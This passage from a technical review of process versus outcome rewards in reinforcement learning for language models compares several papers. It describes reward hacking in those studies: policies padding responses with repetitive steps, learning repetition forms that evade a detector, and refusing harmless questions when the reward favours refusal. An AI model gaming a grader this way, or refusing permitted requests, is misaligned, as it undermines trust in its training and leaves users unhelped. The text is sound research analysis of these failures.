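Even the combined reward failed when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores. The policy began writing long, repetitive responses that still ended in right answers, and training collapsed within five updates. The answer check accepted these responses, and the grader's training data contained no such repetition. Giving a reward of 0 to responses flagged as repetitive didn't help much, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

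### DeepSeek's decision

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in R1's development and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts the reasons. DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also wrote that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs its own retraining pipeline. *DeepSeek-R1* also raises the reward hacking and retraining objections against learned graders of final answers.

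DeepSeek used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, which a program can't easily check. It used them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. It applied the helpfulness model only to the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but applied the safety model to the reasoning trace as well.

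By November 2025, DeepSeek had partly changed course. Shao and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath-V2 on a learned verifier's scores and alternated between improving the verifier and improving the policy, accepting the retraining that DeepSeek had once cited as a drawback. Their verifier scores whole proofs, so they still avoided step scores and the need to divide proofs into steps. The change applied to proofs, so it is compatible with DeepSeek's earlier decision, which concerned problems with checkable answers.

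### Rewards that teach a model to refuse

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a reward checks more of a response. Each example paired an image with a question, and the model had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. They trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes by imitation, then with GRPO on one of three rewards.

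They call the simplest reward "outcome-only", but it never checks whether an answer is right. It looks for refusal phrases and compares them with a label for the question:

| Question | Refuses | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The reward's only other terms concern form, such as length and repetition. A wrong answer to a harmless question gets the same reward as a right one, so the results for this reward are weak evidence about the effects of rewarding correct answers.

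The scores also favour refusal. If the terms for form are ignored, a model scores higher on average by refusing whenever its estimated probability that a question is risky is above one in three. In the training set of clear cases, 234 of the 649 questions were risky. Refusing every question would have earned an average of +0.12, compared with −0.12 for answering every question.

The second reward shrinks these scores, makes answering the better choice on ambiguous questions, and adds

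3 × √(share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response)

This is only a rough check of correctness, since a sentence saying that sales rose shares most of its words with one saying that they fell. The third reward adds keyword checks of visual evidence. It gives the model points for naming things that another model listed as visible in the image, and deducts points for words found in neither that list nor the reference answer.

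A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged whether each response was hacking, for example by refusing needlessly or giving a generic answer. These are the rates on clear cases:

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Outcome-only" | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With answer matching | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With keyword checks added | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

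At every model size, answer matching reduced hacking and the keyword checks then increased it. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to responses that name objects without using them to answer the question. The penalty for unlisted words might also contribute, because it can punish accurate details. Including ambiguous questions raised the 2B model's rates to 48.1%, 30.6% and 36.7%.

They also argue that reinforcement learning creates new failures. In several settings, hacking was more common among responses that earned more reward than the imitation-trained model's. This shows that the reward favours hacking, but the imitation-trained model might have been hacking on the same questions. Better evidence comes from a direct comparison, in which the judge scored both models' responses from 0 to 10. Training on the "outcome-only" reward lowered the average score by 0.98 points for the 2B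 model and 0.64 for the 32B model. With answer matching, the average rose at every size, although 26.4% of the 32B model's responses still got worse.

Yao and colleagues got a better result from visual evidence in a separate task, chart question answering. A model judged whether the image supported the response's main claims, replacing keyword matching, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that evidence checks help only when the verifier is reliable. That seems likely, but the comparison changes the task as well as the verifier. They also used the same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to judge the claims and to measure hacking, so the policy may partly have learned what that model rates highly.

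In another chart experiment, the model received reward only for format. The reward grew by a factor of 4.7 and accuracy by a factor of 1.1.

Finally, Yao and colleagues tested an extreme reward that gave +5 for one exact refusal sentence, +1 for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for anything else. GRPO produced hacking rates of 48–53%, while RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others, produced 67–68%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% with the 2B model to 45.5% with the 8B model. The researchers recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. But since this reward favors refusals, a lower rate may only mean that the algorithm learned to refuse more slowly.

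### Filtering the training examples

A developer can use step scores without paying the policy for them. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, describe a method called PROF, which uses the scores only to decide which responses to train on. For each response it computes

consistency = (average step score − penalty) × o

where o is +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The penalty applies to responses with only one step or too many steps. PROF sorts right and wrong answers separately, keeps as even a mix of the two as it can, and trains on the survivors with ordinary outcome rewards. Among the right answers, it keeps those with the best step scores. One version chooses among the wrong answers at random, and another tries to remove those with mostly sound steps.

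Suppose PROF keeps four of eight responses. If five are right, it keeps two of those five, so it will probably discard a lucky answer with poor step scores. Training then neither reinforces nor discourages that response. But if only two are right, PROF keeps both, however bad their reasoning. Padding a response with easy steps can still help it get kept, because they raise its average step score, but it can't increase the reward.

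Ye and colleagues compared PROF with an outcome reward alone and with a reward that added the average step score to the outcome. These are average accuracies on five maths benchmarks:

| Starting model | Outcome reward | Step scores added | PROF, right answers only | PROF, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
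| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Adding the step scores to the reward did worse than ignoring them, because the policy learned to write long, repetitive steps. Filtering correct answers did better than the outcome reward for all three models. PROF generates and grades extra responses, but it still outperformed GRPO when Ye and colleagues matched the compute used by the two methods.

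The grader was only somewhat better than chance at finding flawed reasoning. Before training, Claude judged that 26% of the 7B model's right answers had flawed reasoning. Discarding the half with the lowest step scores removed 66% of these flawed answers, while discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. After training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flawed reasoning in 8% of the outcome-trained model's right answers and 6% of the PROF model's. Both audits assess only the written reasoning. Rewarding how that reasoning reads may not change how the model produces its answer, so other tests are also necessary, such as measuring how much the reasoning causally affects the answer.

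### Comparing wrong answers with each other

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep step scores in the reward but limit what a wrong answer can gain from them. Their method, PROGRS, gives each response an overall process score S, with a penalty when the scores of neighbouring steps vary a lot. The advantage is then

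A = A_outcome + λ × S′

where λ sets the weight of the process score. For a right answer, S′ is S. For a wrong answer, S′ is S minus the average S of all the wrong answers to that question.

In the triangle example, two of eight responses were right, so each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. Suppose one wrong answer is fluent and gets a process score of 0.8, the wrong answers average 0.6, and λ is 1. Without centring, its advantage would be −0.58 + 0.8 = +0.22, so training would reinforce it. With centring, its advantage would be −0.58 + (0.8 − 0.6) = −0.38, so training would still discourage it.

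In a real case from the paper, the model had to maximise (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. It assumed all four numbers were equal and answered 3/4, but the maximum is (1 + √5)/4, about 0.81. Its argument was orderly and had a process score of 0.736. The wrong answers averaged 0.643, so centring, which subtracts that average, cut the bonus to 0.093.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues apply centring only to wrong answers, which makes those answers less likely on average. This is the point of the method, but they say that centring only reduces noise and leaves the average update unchanged. That would hold if they subtracted the same amount from every response.

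They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with eight responses per question and averaged ten runs:

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 68.4% | 48.8% | 31.3% |
| PROGRS without centring | 67.8% | 54.0% | 30.8% |
| PROGRS | 74.9% | 59.0% | 35.1% |

So without centring, the step scores did not help on two of these three benchmarks. Results were less consistent with a 7B policy. For example, PROGRS led on MATH-500, but an outcome-only model beat it by 66% to 57% on AMC 2023.

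PROGRS does little about false positives. With a process score of 0.3, a false positive in the triangle example would get 1.73 + 0.3 = +2.03, while a sound solution with a score of 0.9 would get +2.63, so training would reinforce both. The reported results cover only final answers, so they don't show whether the reasoning became sounder.

### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* uses step scores only when every response to a question fails and GRPO would learn nothing. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, it applies ordinary GRPO, and if every answer is right, it leaves the grader off. If every answer is wrong, step j of response i gets

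A_ij = (c_ij − mean)/std

where c_ij is the sum of the scores for that step and all later ones. The mean and standard deviation cover every step of every response in the group.

Most of the benefit seems to come from restricting when the grader is used. When a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained only on the product of its step scores, it averaged 10.0% accuracy over six maths benchmarks. Using that product only on groups in which every answer was wrong raised the average to 26.7%. The full method reached 27.8%, compared with 24.8% for GRPO. The paper reports a gain of about 20% over GRPO, but this is an average of relative gains, and one benchmark's 84% gain accounts for most of it. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points for this model and 1.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

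A second grader that took no part in training gives the best evidence on hacking. The researchers scored responses with both graders:

| Training | Training grader | Second grader |
|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The two policies earned almost the same answer reward, so the high score of 0.51 mostly reflects what one grader happens to like.

The all-wrong condition is often met. After one pass of GRPO training, the smaller model still failed every attempt on 40% of the MATH problems and 78% of a harder set. The grader would therefore determine many of the updates, and the paper's analysis shows that the grader's scores match correctness worst on hard problems.

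Summing later scores also brings back the incentive to pad responses with extra steps. Suppose a group contains two wrong responses, one with three steps and one with six, and every step scores 0.8. The first step gets an advantage of +1.84 in the longer response and 0 in the shorter one. The paper proves that shifting or rescaling all the sums in a group equally doesn't change the advantages, but padding changes some sums more than others. However, the policy can benefit from padding only on questions that it never gets right.

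### What outcomes can reveal about steps

If step graders are so easy to exploit, it would help to know whether step feedback is necessary at all. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give a theoretical answer. They assume that each step has a true reward. With process feedback, the learner sees every step's reward. With outcome feedback, it sees only their sum:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H

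The learner can still estimate the step rewards by finding a function whose totals fit the observed ones. When it uses this function to predict a policy's average reward, then with probability 1 − δ the error is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ)/n)

H is the number of steps, N is the number of reward functions considered, and n is the number of responses in the data. C measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often the policy takes a given step in a given situation to how often the data does. Doubling the number of steps requires eight times as much data for the same guarantee, which is a large increase but far slower than exponential growth. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback is statistically no harder to learn from than process feedback, up to factors of this kind.

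This is surprising because errors could cancel out, with too much credit for one step and too little for another. The proof shows that such errors can be detected if many different paths pass through the same situations. But a language model's situation includes everything it has written so far, so two responses never reach the same situation again after they diverge. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C becomes a ratio between probabilities of whole responses when a model writes token by token. If a new policy is twice as likely to take each of 20 steps, that ratio is 2²⁰, or about a million.

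False positives cause a more basic problem because they break the assumption that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. Suppose each valid step in the triangle example is worth 1/3:

| Response | Step rewards | True sum | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| False formula, false multiplication, answer 12 | 0, 0, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Right formula and multiplication, then half of 24 is 14 | 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 2/3 | 0 |

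The theorem requires the true sum, but the learner receives the result of the answer check. To fit a reward of 1 for the false positive, the learner has to credit false steps. More data with the same error won't correct this.

The assumption holds if the step rewards are defined differently, for example as 1 for a final step that gives the right answer and 0 for every other step. But the theorem would then be about learning to get right answers, and it wouldn't show that valid steps can be identified from outcomes.

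Jia and colleagues also prove that rewarding each step for how much it changes the expected outcome leads to the same best policy as rewarding the outcome itself. Using the expected outcome after each step as the reward lacks this guarantee. For example, suppose a model with an 80% chance of success writes five filler steps that leave the chance unchanged. Rewarding the chance itself would give 0.8 for each filler step, or 4 in total, but rewarding the change would give nothing.

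In *Attention as a Compass*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a related reward: they let the model continue from selected steps, check the final answers, and reward each step by the change in success rate since the previous branching point and since the start. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 57.2%, compared with 55.0% for GRPO, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 68.7%, compared with 66.3%, with a 7-billion-parameter model. The method has no learned grader to exploit, but a false step that leads to the right answer still earns credit.
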